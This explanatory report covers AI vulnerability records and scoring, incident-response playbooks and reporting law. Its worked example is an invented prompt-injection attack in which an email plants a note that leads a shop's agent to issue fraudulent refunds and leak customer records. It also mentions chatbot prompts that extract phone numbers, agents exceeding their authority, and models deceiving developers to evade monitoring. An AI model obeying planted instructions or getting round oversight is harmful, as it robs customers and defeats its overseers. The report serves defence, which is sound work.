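A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules such as reporting privately and keeping no more data than necessary. HackerOne publishes a standard version that companies can adopt. US copyright law also exempts some security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe these exemptions as limited. In 2026 they still called safe harbours "essential", which suggests that researchers cannot yet rely on having one.

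A developer's promise binds only that developer, so if the researcher tries the same prompts on two competitors' chatbots, each of those companies would have to make its own promise. The people whose phone numbers appear in the replies haven't agreed to anything, so the researcher should delete each number after confirming that it is real and put a redacted example in the report.

Clear limits would answer most of the objection, which some developers might raise, that a broad safe harbour gives criminals an excuse. If the rules allow 500 prompts and require a report within a week, a thief caught with a million addresses can't claim protection as a researcher after sending a million prompts and reporting nothing.

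### A record of the leak

The researcher tries 20 wordings 15 times each. Four of the wordings cause a data leak, in 36 of their 60 combined tries, and the other 16 never do. A good record would look something like the table below. The last column shows whether a CVE record has a field for the information.

| Field | Entry | Field in a CVE record? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number assigned by the database | Yes |
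| Affected system | The developer's chatbot, on its public website | Yes |
| Model snapshot and settings | Release of 14 October 2026, default settings, new conversation for each try | **Only partly**, as a version or date |
| Description | Prints real people's contact details when asked to continue a list | Yes |
| Type of weakness | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | Yes |
| Prompts tried | 20 wordings, 15 times each, with the full text sent privately to the developer | **No** |
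| Success rate | 36 of 300 tries overall (12%), and 36 of 60 (60%) with the four wordings that worked | **No** |
| How successes were confirmed | The name, address and number appear together on a public web page | **No** |
| Other models affected | Model B leaked in 5 of 60 tries with the same four wordings, model C in none of 60 | **No**, since separate products normally get separate records |
| Severity | CVSS 5.3 or 7.5, depending on how serious the loss of privacy is | Yes |
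| Remedy | Filter added on 24 November 2026 | Yes |
| Result of retest | 3 of 60 tries on 1 December 2026 (5%) | **No** |
| Disclosure | Reported on 5 November 2026, exact prompts withheld until 3 February 2027 | Yes |

A CNA could put all of this in the free-text description of a CVE record. But then software could not sort flaws by success rate or alert the users of model B.

The confirmation field is important because language models invent plausible phone numbers. Without it, a developer could reasonably suspect that the 36 numbers the researcher counted were invented. The 12% success rate depends mostly on how many ineffective wordings the researcher happened to try, while the 60% rate is closer to what an attacker who knows the right wordings would get.

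The record for model C should give the result as "none of 60" rather than "not affected", because 60 failed attempts can't rule out a leak rate of just under 5%.

If the website doesn't show which snapshot is running, the researcher can give the date and time of the tests so the developer can look up the snapshot.

### Scoring the leak

The CVSS score in the record is 5.3 if the leaked contact details count as a limited loss of confidentiality and 7.5 if they count as a serious one. Both scores assume that anyone can use the chatbot without an account. Neither score changes after the developer adds the filter, even though an attacker who sends 1,000 prompts would then get about 50 leaks instead of 600.

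Fazelnia and colleagues suggest recalculating scores when a model's behaviour changes and adding measures for dangers such as data poisoning. They acknowledge that frequent recalculation would take a lot of resources and that nobody knows how to measure these dangers consistently. They score their example record 9.0 out of 10 but give only three short reasons and no formula, so a second assessor could not reproduce the score.

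OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It starts from a CVSS score and adds risk factors for agents, such as how independently they act and which tools they can use. AIVSS could help the shop, whose agent pays refunds, but would add little for the leaking chatbot, which has no tools.

The academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also pointed out that a flaw can be minor for each person affected but serious for society. One leaked phone number is usually a nuisance, but a method that extracts a million of them could supply a fraud ring for years. FLARE-AI reports therefore include separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

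### Whether public records are worth the trouble

A public entry can help attackers. With an ordinary bug, that risk falls as customers install the patch, but a leak like this one may never be completely fixed. Longpre and colleagues also warn that any central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep one.

The record above reduces this risk because it leaves out the exact prompts for 90 days. Customers still learn which snapshot leaks and how often, and can add their own filter. But attackers also learn that a leak exists and roughly how to cause it. For a flaw that could help somebody make a weapon, the remaining risk may be too great, and the coordinator should probably tell only the developers. For leaked phone numbers, the benefit of early warning seems to outweigh the risk, especially as the method is a variation on one that researchers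 published in 2023.

Entries also go out of date, because the developer may replace the October snapshot in January. The automatic retests that Cattell and colleagues propose suit flaws like this one, which take 60 prompts to retest. Each entry could then list the date and result of every retest. Once the developer withdraws a snapshot, nobody can test it again, but the old prompts are still useful for checking whether the next model has the same flaw.

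Duplicate reports are harder to deal with. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that people could flood a database with slightly reworded versions of one attack, and suggested software that recognises similar meanings. Such software would catch the simplest rewordings, but the similarity between two prompts doesn't reliably show whether they exploit the same weakness. A better test is whether one repair stops both, though usually only the developer can run it. A database should therefore link similar reports and merge them only after the developer, or an independent panel, has confirmed that they share a cause.

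All this checking costs money. MITRE backs ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their contributions, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Their project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. AVID belongs to a small nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and saves labour by importing records automatically. AVID also built a tool that drafts a report from a single web address, because nearly all its early contributors disliked filling in the long form.

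Automation makes it easy to add entries, but someone still has to be paid to check them. CVE already has this problem, despite having far more money and staff. Developers could cover some of the cost, since they benefit when outsiders test their products for free. But if they paid a database directly, its operators might hesitate to publish entries that embarrass their funders. A fee that every large developer paid into a common fund would reduce that pressure, but nobody has set one up.

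## Writing and using an incident-response playbook for an AI system

The shop can learn from a database entry that its model leaks phone numbers, but the entry is little use while somebody is draining the refund account. The shop needs a playbook for responding to an attack in progress.

### The old and new response lifecycles

Many security teams still follow the four phases of incident response in the 2012 edition of NIST's guide, SP 800-61. NIST replaced that edition in April 2025 with Revision 3, which divides the work among the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework.

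| 2012 phase | 2025 functions | For the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Decide who can stop it, list its tools and documents, cap its refunds |
| Detection and analysis | Detect | Notice odd refunds and find the email that caused them |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | Withdraw its permissions, remove planted text, restore the service |
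| Post-incident activity | The "Improvement" part of Identify | Turn the attack into a test |

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that incidents used to be fairly rare and that teams usually resolved them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version tells teams to share lessons as they learn them rather than wait until the end. It also tells organisations to use whichever lifecycle suits them, so a team with a good four-phase plan doesn't need to rewrite it.

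For AI, a bigger change is that Revision 3 no longer explains how to carry out each step. The NIST team decided that these details change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one fixed document. Instructions for responding to a hijacked agent therefore have to come from other sources.

### Logs and switches to prepare

An investigator can learn a lot about an ordinary break-in from the affected machine's disk, but a hijacked agent may leave no evidence there because it only read an email and used tools it had permission to use.

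*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five things to record at a minimum: the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls, its document searches, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists twelve, and two of the additions are especially useful to the shop. The model's version would show whether the developer changed the model just before the trouble started. A shared tracking number would link an email to the search, reply and refund that followed it, even though three different systems recorded them.

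These logs contain customers' complaints and addresses, so a thief would want them too. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls and a time limit on storage. But they also imagine a company discovering that a prompt injection has been working for three weeks. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, it will have no records of the attack's first week.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own logs. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) recommends keeping them on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that a missing entry can be detected.

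The other preparation is to install separate switches for turning off refunds, outgoing mail, customer searches and saved notes. If the only switch turns off the whole agent, the person on duty may hesitate to use it on a busy Saturday. Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to withdraw an agent's access to one connector within minutes, without reinstalling the application.

### Recognising an attack

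A successful prompt injection looks to a network monitor like any other request that the server answered normally. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore suggest combining a search for known attack phrases, a classifier that identifies the intent behind a message, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. For example, a burst of refusals followed by a success may mean that somebody kept rewording a request until it worked.

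For the shop, the payment system is probably the best place to look, because a refund for an order the customer's email never mentioned is suspicious no matter how the attacker worded the email.

The playbook also has to define an incident. A July 2025 OWASP guide, quoted in a presentation by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), found no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation by Kumakaw from Google's trust and safety team, separates cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The Coalition for Secure AI includes biased answers and deepfakes in its list of incident types. Those may deserve a response, but not necessarily immediately or from the same people. The shop could limit this playbook to cases where the agent moves money, reveals data or changes its own notes or instructions without authority.

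Meghnagi and colleagues describe OWASP's method for rating severity. The team scores five kinds of impact from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and the highest score becomes the overall rating. In an invented example, an attack on the email agent might score 2 for the agent's performance, 4 for data, 1 for availability, 3 for money and reputation, and 2 for the effort of repair. The overall rating would be 4, even though the average is 2.4. This seems right, because leaking customers' addresses is serious even if the agent still works.

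### Stopping the damage without destroying the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI advises teams to make forensic copies before containment. For models with memory, its containment steps include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which will delete the evidence if the team hasn't copied it yet. But an agent that makes payments may pay out more money while the team copies everything.

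The shop can avoid both problems by withdrawing the agent's permissions first, then copying the evidence, and then cleaning up. Withdrawing a permission does not alter the agent's memory. Dehghantanha similarly recommends pausing the agent's tools, letting it only simulate actions, and keeping the state of the session for investigators.

The team should copy:

- the original emails, including their hidden text and headers
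- everything the model received, including its standing instructions
- the model's exact replies and tool calls
- its saved notes and the documents it read, as they were at the time
- the model version and settings
- the matching records from the mailbox and the payment system

A screenshot of the lamp email would not show the instruction written in white text. Sending the email to the agent again may produce a different reply, so investigators have to reconstruct the attack mainly from the system's records.

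AI tools can help investigators read thousands of log entries, but Meghnagi and colleagues warn that commercial models may refuse to analyse malicious text. They suggest keeping another model ready in an isolated environment. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that attackers can target the analysis tools too. For example, an investigator who pastes a hostile email into an assistant with access to company files could cause a second incident.

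### Eradication without a patch

No patch will make the model immune to prompt injection, so the shop can only remove this attack and make the next one less harmful.

The first job is to remove the attacker's text from everywhere the agent might read it again. Deleting a poisoned document from the policy folder may not be enough, because the agent searches an index built from the documents, and the index can keep a copy. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends rebuilding the index after removing poisoned data. The shop should also replace any passwords or access keys the agent could have revealed, and narrow the permissions the attacker used.

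A playbook should record all this as "attack path closed", because "vulnerability removed" would be untrue.

Rolling back to an earlier copy is safe only if the team knows when the tampering began and has a copy from before then. The copy also has to be of the part that was tampered with. Restoring last month's model, for example, does not remove instructions that an attacker planted in the agent's notes. The earlier copy may also lack recent security fixes or fail to work with newer parts of the system.

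Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to rerun both ordinary tasks and their saved attacks after any repair, because a stricter instruction about refunds, for example, might also make the agent refuse honest customers.

### Who can stop the agent

Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation's policy should state which roles can disconnect or shut down technology, and note that senior leaders may keep that decision for themselves when a service is critical. The Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer does the work, the legal team advises and the communications team is informed.

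That arrangement is too slow as a first step for the shop, whose lawyer doesn't work on Saturdays. It also gives no role to the finance manager, who controls the refund queue. A better rule would let the analyst on duty withdraw the agent's permissions immediately, because this takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The incident commander would decide whether to shut the agent down completely.

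The model's provider has separate powers and duties. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its basic safeguards and the computers it runs on. It makes organisations that use the model responsible for what they put into it, for filters in their own application and for detecting incidents. For the email agent, the division would be roughly as follows.

| Task | The shop | The model's provider |
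|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch refunds, replies and customer searches | Look for the same attack against many customers |
| Contain | Withdraw permissions or switch off the agent | Block the attack or suspend access to the model |
| Keep evidence | Save emails, notes, documents and refund records | Save its own request logs and the model's exact version |
| Eradicate | Remove planted text and narrow permissions | Improve filters or retrain the model |
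| Recover | Decide when customers can use the agent again | Offer an earlier or repaired model |

The connector's maker has to repair the connector, and may also hold logs that neither of the others has.

Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may notice an attack sooner than any one customer because it sees activity across all of them. They also want contracts to specify when a provider can act on its own, for example by deactivating a service immediately. Before an incident, the shop should find out whether its provider could cut off the model without warning, and it should keep enough staff available to answer email by hand. In 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI announced a further framework on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

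### A hostile email, hour by hour

All figures in this example are invented. The agent can save short notes about customers and read them later. On Thursday, an attacker uses an email to trick the agent into saving a note with an instruction to obey messages containing a certain order number.

The attacker starts sending those messages at 06:00 on Saturday. About 20 an hour succeed. Each successful message makes the agent refund $50 to an account the attacker controls and send the attacker ten customers' names, addresses and purchases. The payment system checks for unusual totals every three hours, so the first alert comes at 09:00.

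| Time | Decision | Who takes it | Cost or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 09:00 | Investigate the alert by opening three refunds | Analyst on duty | During the next 15 minutes the attacker gets $250 and 50 customer records |
| 09:15 | Withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds and send mail | Analyst, with authority given in advance | Staff check and send its drafts by hand, at $50 an hour |
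| 09:20 | Freeze the refund queue | Finance manager | Saves $600 but delays two honest customers' refunds |
| 09:30 | Copy the evidence before anyone cleans up | Incident commander | Repairs start half an hour later |
| 10:30 | Switch off the agent, after an engineer finds the planted note | Incident commander | Staff write every reply themselves, at $100 an hour |
| 11:30 | Search the logs back to Thursday | Incident commander | Four hours of reading, which reveals 20 more leaked records |
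| 12:00 | Ask the provider and the connector's maker to keep their logs | Incident commander | Two more companies learn of the attack |
| 13:00 | Decide which customers and authorities to tell | Head of the shop, advised by a lawyer on call | Legal fees and angry customers |
| 15:00 | Restore the notes from Wednesday night's copy | Head of customer service, advised by the engineer | Loses all genuine notes since Wednesday |
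| 17:00 | Restart the agent, allowing it only to write drafts | Head of customer service, unless the security lead objects | $50 an hour for checking |
| Monday 10:00 | Allow automatic refunds again, up to $1,500 a day in total | Head of customer service and finance manager | Another attack could take $1,500 a day |

By 09:15 the agent has issued 65 fraudulent refunds worth $3,250. Freezing the queue stops 12 of them, so the shop loses $2,650. It also cannot get back the 670 customer records.

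The analyst can withdraw the permissions before being sure of an attack. An hour of unnecessary checking costs $50, while an hour of the attack costs $1,000 in refunds alone. Stopping the agent is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%, even without counting the harm from the leaked records. The analyst could reasonably have acted at 09:00 and opened the three refunds afterwards.

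If the incident commander had insisted on copying the evidence before withdrawing any permissions, the half-hour delay would have led to the loss of another $500 and another 100 customer records.

The most damaging decision, made before the incident, was not to have the payment system check for unusual totals every 15 minutes. If it had, the analyst would have received the alert at about 06:15 and stopped the attack by 06:30, after ten refunds and 100 leaked records.

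On Saturday afternoon, the engineer changes the connector so that the agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote the email and refund only that customer's orders. The engineer then runs 300 tests on a copy of the agent, using the attacker's emails and many variations of them. The model still tries to obey the emails six times, but the connector blocks every attempt. That is good enough to restart the agent in draft mode, because a person will read each reply. Automatic refunds also need the daily limit, because 300 tests without a successful attack cannot rule out a rare success.

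The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing an incident within one to two weeks of its end. In its review, the shop should examine why the payment system checked for problems so rarely, and it should add the attacker's emails to the agent's regular tests.

### How the published guides would have handled it

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (November 2025) announced the coalition's framework, the most detailed of the three guides compared here.

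| | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP | Dehghantanha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | July 2025 | 2026 |
| Scope | Language models, document search and agents | Generative AI applications | Agents that use tools |
| Form | Long framework with six sample playbooks | General guide with cases and a severity scale | Six-line checklist and a short procedure |
| Best use | Writing a full playbook | Training a security team that is new to AI | Checking a playbook for gaps |
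| Known trial in a real organisation | None | None | None |

One of the coalition's six sample playbooks covers prompt injection. The first step is to check for known malicious wording. If there is any, the next step depends on how the text arrived. The playbook calls for suspending the session and asking a person to review it if the text came from a user, filtering or re-ranking the documents if it came from a web search, and taking the agent offline if it was in an agent's configuration. The steps after that are to alert the security team and record the incident.

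This would have been a poor guide on Saturday morning. An email from a stranger could count as a user's message or as retrieved text, and neither branch includes withdrawing the agent's permissions or freezing refunds. The sample also starts from suspicious wording, but the shop's first clue was that money was leaving. The framework's general advice is better because it includes disabling an agent's tools.

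The coalition wrote its samples for CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out a playbook's steps. But the prompt-injection sample uses a "decision" step, which is missing from the coalition's list of CACAO step types. Software that follows the standard strictly would probably reject the sample. It looks as though nobody ran it before publishing it.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security practitioners who don't know generative AI well. It opens with cases such as EchoLeak and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer, then explains how to tell AI incidents from ordinary ones by looking at each layer of the system. The guide would help the shop's analyst more before an incident than during one.

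Dehghantanha's checklist is short enough to use at 09:00. It includes isolating the agent automatically, revoking its credentials, saving its memory, changing its keys and testing the repair. His longer procedure also includes freezing queues, which would have saved the shop $600. But the checklist doesn't specify who can give the orders, and it works only for an organisation that has already written the procedures needed for two of its entries, "follow containment runbook" and "notify stakeholders".

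None of these guides replaces a plan for working with outsiders, which a separate playbook from the US cybersecurity agency CISA covers.

### An agent that responds to its own incidents

The shop's analyst needed 15 minutes to read an alert and act on it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent could carry out the response itself in seconds.

AIR is software that runs alongside an agent. A developer writes rules in plain English, each with three parts: the tool that activates the rule, the condition to check and the repair to make. For example, after the agent runs code, a rule might require it to check whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, looks for others and abandons its original task. It then writes a second rule that blocks similar plans in future.

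Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One ran code, one controlled objects in a simulated home and one used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether AIR had dealt with it. Adding up their results for each type of risk gives these totals:

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
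|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

These results support the claim in the paper's abstract that all success rates exceeded 90%. The introduction gives a repair success rate above 95% in every setting, but the rate in the simulated home was lower.

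The code agent's perfect repair rate excludes 445 incidents (78% of the total) of types that the paper treats as impossible to undo, such as deleting a file or posting it online. The leak of the shop's customer records is also of this type. A fast response to such incidents can only prevent further harm.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the written repair steps and let the agents work out their own. The repair rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and the agents took about a third longer. (The 98% covers only the incidents that AIR detected.) This is some of the better evidence that writing a procedure in advance helps, though the study tested software agents, not human analysts.

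Detection took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repair took another 11 to 26 seconds. The checks slowed harmless tasks by 40% in the browser and 44% in the simulated home. The delay hardly matters for an email agent, since few customers will notice another half-minute.

GPT-5 could write usable rules itself, but they were less reliable. They detected 85% of the code agent's incidents, and some required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

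The experiments leave several questions open for the shop:

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks in the simulated home or 35 in the browser. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be several per cent. The browser agent also finished only 8 of its 35 tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agent that answers 700 emails a day would wrongly stop seven times a day.

**New attacks.** Xiao and colleagues ran the same set of tasks three times to test whether the new rules prevented repeats. The code agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. The test didn't include new attacks, but an attacker who sees an email fail will write a different one.

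In AIR, the agent decides whether its own action caused an incident. An email that can trick the agent into sending out customer records might also trick it into concluding that nothing is wrong. A separate model, or an ordinary program that compares refunds with orders, would be harder to trick in this way.

One of the browser rules has the agent close a phishing email and delete it from the inbox. This protects the user but removes evidence an investigator would want.

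The most promising use for the shop is an automatic check that would withdraw the agent's permissions after the first suspicious refund and leave the rest of the response to people. It would not have to catch every fraudulent refund, because one detection would be enough to stop the series.

### How many organisations are ready

Meghnagi and colleagues write that very few security organisations have a documented response to an attack like the one on the shop, but they give no figure. They cite a 2026 survey by their employer, Deloitte, which sells advice on such matters. It found that 74% of organisations expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents by 2027, and 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

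The 21% does not measure how many companies have a playbook. A company may have a committee that approves every agent but not know how to stop one, and a small company with no governance model may have a good one-page procedure. The figure is also probably too high, because respondents judged their own maturity.

A more useful survey would cover whether the organisation has written steps for responding to a hijacked agent, whether it has practised them in the past year, and how many minutes it took to withdraw the agent's permissions. The last answer is the hardest to exaggerate if the organisation has to supply the log.

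The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, along with practical drills. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest starting with a prompt injection that steals information from a company's documents. In a discussion, everyone may agree that the analyst will switch off refunds, but a drill on a test copy will show whether the analyst has the password to do so.

### An annex or a new playbook

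Publications on AI incident response disagree about existing playbooks less than some of their titles suggest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that traditional playbooks "simply weren't designed to handle" the problems that AI agents bring, but the coalition leaves general incident response to NIST's guide and covers only what is specific to AI. *When the Playbook Breaks* concludes that organisations should extend their existing programmes in stages. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) summarises another framework for AI incidents, which the institute presents as an extension of existing response.

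The shop's Saturday incident supports writing the AI guidance as an annex to an existing incident-response plan. Freezing payments, saving logs, calling suppliers and telling customers are all familiar tasks. The new material would fit on a page or two and would cover which permissions to withdraw, where the agent keeps its notes, what to copy before cleaning them, and what tests the agent has to pass before it restarts.

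A separate AI playbook could also delay the response in the first few minutes. At 09:00 the analyst knows only that refunds are unusually high. The cause could be a prompt injection, a stolen password or a mistake in the payment software. If each had its own playbook, the analyst would have to diagnose the problem before choosing one. A shared first page avoids this, because withdrawing the agent's permissions and freezing the queue are sensible in all three cases.

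The case for an annex is weaker for companies that build models, which also have to deal with the model theft and misaligned behaviour that Gekker and colleagues put largely outside established practice. Restoring a backup does not undo a theft of weights. When an agent exceeds its authority without any attacker, there is no intruder's account to block, and the agent may have access to the systems that responders are using to investigate it. Responders then need to be able to stop the agent through a system it cannot access, and to talk to each other on a separate channel. Developers should write and rehearse procedures for these incidents separately, though they can still use the ordinary playbook for calling staff, preserving evidence and informing customers.

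## Reporting an AI security incident and sharing what was learned

At 13:00 on the Saturday of the attack, the head of the shop knows that a stranger has taken hundreds of customers' names, addresses and purchase histories, and has to decide whom to tell. India, California, New York and the European Union all have rules on reporting AI incidents, but most of these rules cover only the developers of the largest models or incidents that cause severe harm. The shop's clearest duty to report comes from the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data-protection law, which does not mention AI.

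### Who has to report, to whom and by when

| Rule | Who must report what | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, CERT-In | Public and private bodies: AI-related security incidents | 6 hours after noticing | CERT-In | No general duty to publish | A year in prison, a fine, or both, under older directions |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: "critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody may soon die or be seriously injured | Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
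| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers: nearly the same incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority as in California | Yearly anonymous summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish | Set by each member state |
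| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers: serious incidents | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No general duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

CERT-In has the broadest reporting rule. Its November guidelines tell government and private bodies to report every AI-related security incident within six hours, Aryan writes. The guidelines include no penalty, but CERT-In's April 2022 directions under the Information Technology Act already required reports within six hours for a list of incidents that includes data leaks and attacks on AI applications. A company that ignores those directions risks prosecution, whatever the legal status of the newer guidelines.

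California's rule is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means, roughly, that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
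- The developer loses control of a model, which kills or injures somebody.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Apart from billion-dollar damage, only the last of these can happen without anybody being hurt.

The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. An analysis by the California State Assembly counts them from the incident itself, which is wrong under the final text. The difference could matter a great deal if a company takes months to notice an incident.

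New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act adopts much of California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, says the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a developer could delay its report by delaying its formal finding of an incident. California's deadline runs from discovery, which its law doesn't define, so a company there has more room to argue that it was still investigating.

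New York's final version also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states' laws require any company that trains a frontier model to report its incidents, but they allow fines for failing to report only against "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

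An EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, while California's maximum fine for one unreported incident is $1 million.

The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, so they will have little practical effect before then. The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. They cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026.

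The Act requires providers of these models to report without undue delay but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the provider resolves the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's reporting requirement still applies to it.

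### The shop's leak under each rule

Suppose that the shop is in Ireland and that 40 of the 670 customers whose records leaked live in India.

California's and New York's laws don't apply to the shop, because it has never trained a model. The developer of its model is probably covered, but it has nothing to report either, since the attack injured nobody and cost the shop $2,650. The agent isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the reporting duty for general-purpose models falls on their providers. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so a very large leak caused by a model might oblige its provider to report, but a leak of 670 shopping records probably wouldn't.

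CERT-In's rule seems to apply, because CERT-In expects foreign companies that serve Indian users to follow its directions, though it would have trouble enforcing them against a shop with no office in India. The analyst saw the alert at 09:00, so the report is due by 15:00. The search of the logs began at 11:30 and took four hours, so the deadline passes half an hour before the shop knows about the last 20 leaked records. The shop should report 650 records as a provisional figure and correct it later. Its playbook also left the decision about reporting until 13:00, two hours before the deadline. The shop should move that decision to the first hour.

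Under the GDPR, the shop must notify Ireland's data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This leak fairly clearly does, because a thief who knows that a customer bought a lamp, and where the customer lives, can write a convincing email about a refund. If the risk to customers is high, the shop must also tell them without undue delay. The shop can send the authority an incomplete notice by Tuesday morning and add to it later. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notices to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so the shop should check which version is in force.

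If the model's provider or the connector's maker handles customer data for the shop and notices the leak first, the GDPR requires it to tell the shop without undue delay. That duty may help the shop more than anything in the AI laws, because a provider can see the same attack hitting many of the businesses it serves.

A shop in California with only American customers might have no legal duty to report. The state's ordinary breach law covers details such as social security numbers and passwords, and probably wouldn't cover a list of names, addresses and purchases.

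### Serious incidents that need no report

The American definitions leave out some of the incidents that security specialists worry about most. Suppose an employee of an AI developer copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them to a foreign government. California requires the developer to report the theft only if someone is injured or killed as a result, which will be too late for the warning to be of much use. A company that signed the EU's code would have to report the same theft within five days.

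The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 uses a wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that leads to damage to, or loss of, property. But this definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, so it doesn't add to what the company has to report.

An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers could also fall outside the Californian rule. If the agent does $5 million of damage and hurts nobody, the developer has to report the incident only if the agent deceived the developer to get around monitoring and, by doing so, showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an incentive to conclude that the risk was small.

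New York could close some of these gaps without a new law, since the office that will run the RAISE Act can make rules and add reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. Both states would accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead if it were at least as strict as their own, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

### What the public and other companies will learn

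A report in California must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same four items. From these, the state learns that something has happened and which company to call. They don't include the attacker's prompts, the model's version or anything else that would let another developer recognise the attack.

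Other developers won't see the reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. The law allows the state to share these reports but doesn't require it to.

The public will have to rely on the yearly summaries, which may contain very little. If three of the half-dozen best-known developers each report one incident in a year, the state can hardly describe the incidents in detail without revealing the companies involved. It could still publish the method of attack without any details about the company, which would help defenders more than a count of incidents.

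The California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can submit confidential reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to read those from the public.

### CISA's playbook for sharing information

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide for companies that want to report an AI incident to the government voluntarily. It covers only information sharing. An analyst who opened it on Saturday morning would learn what to send to CISA but not how to stop the refunds.

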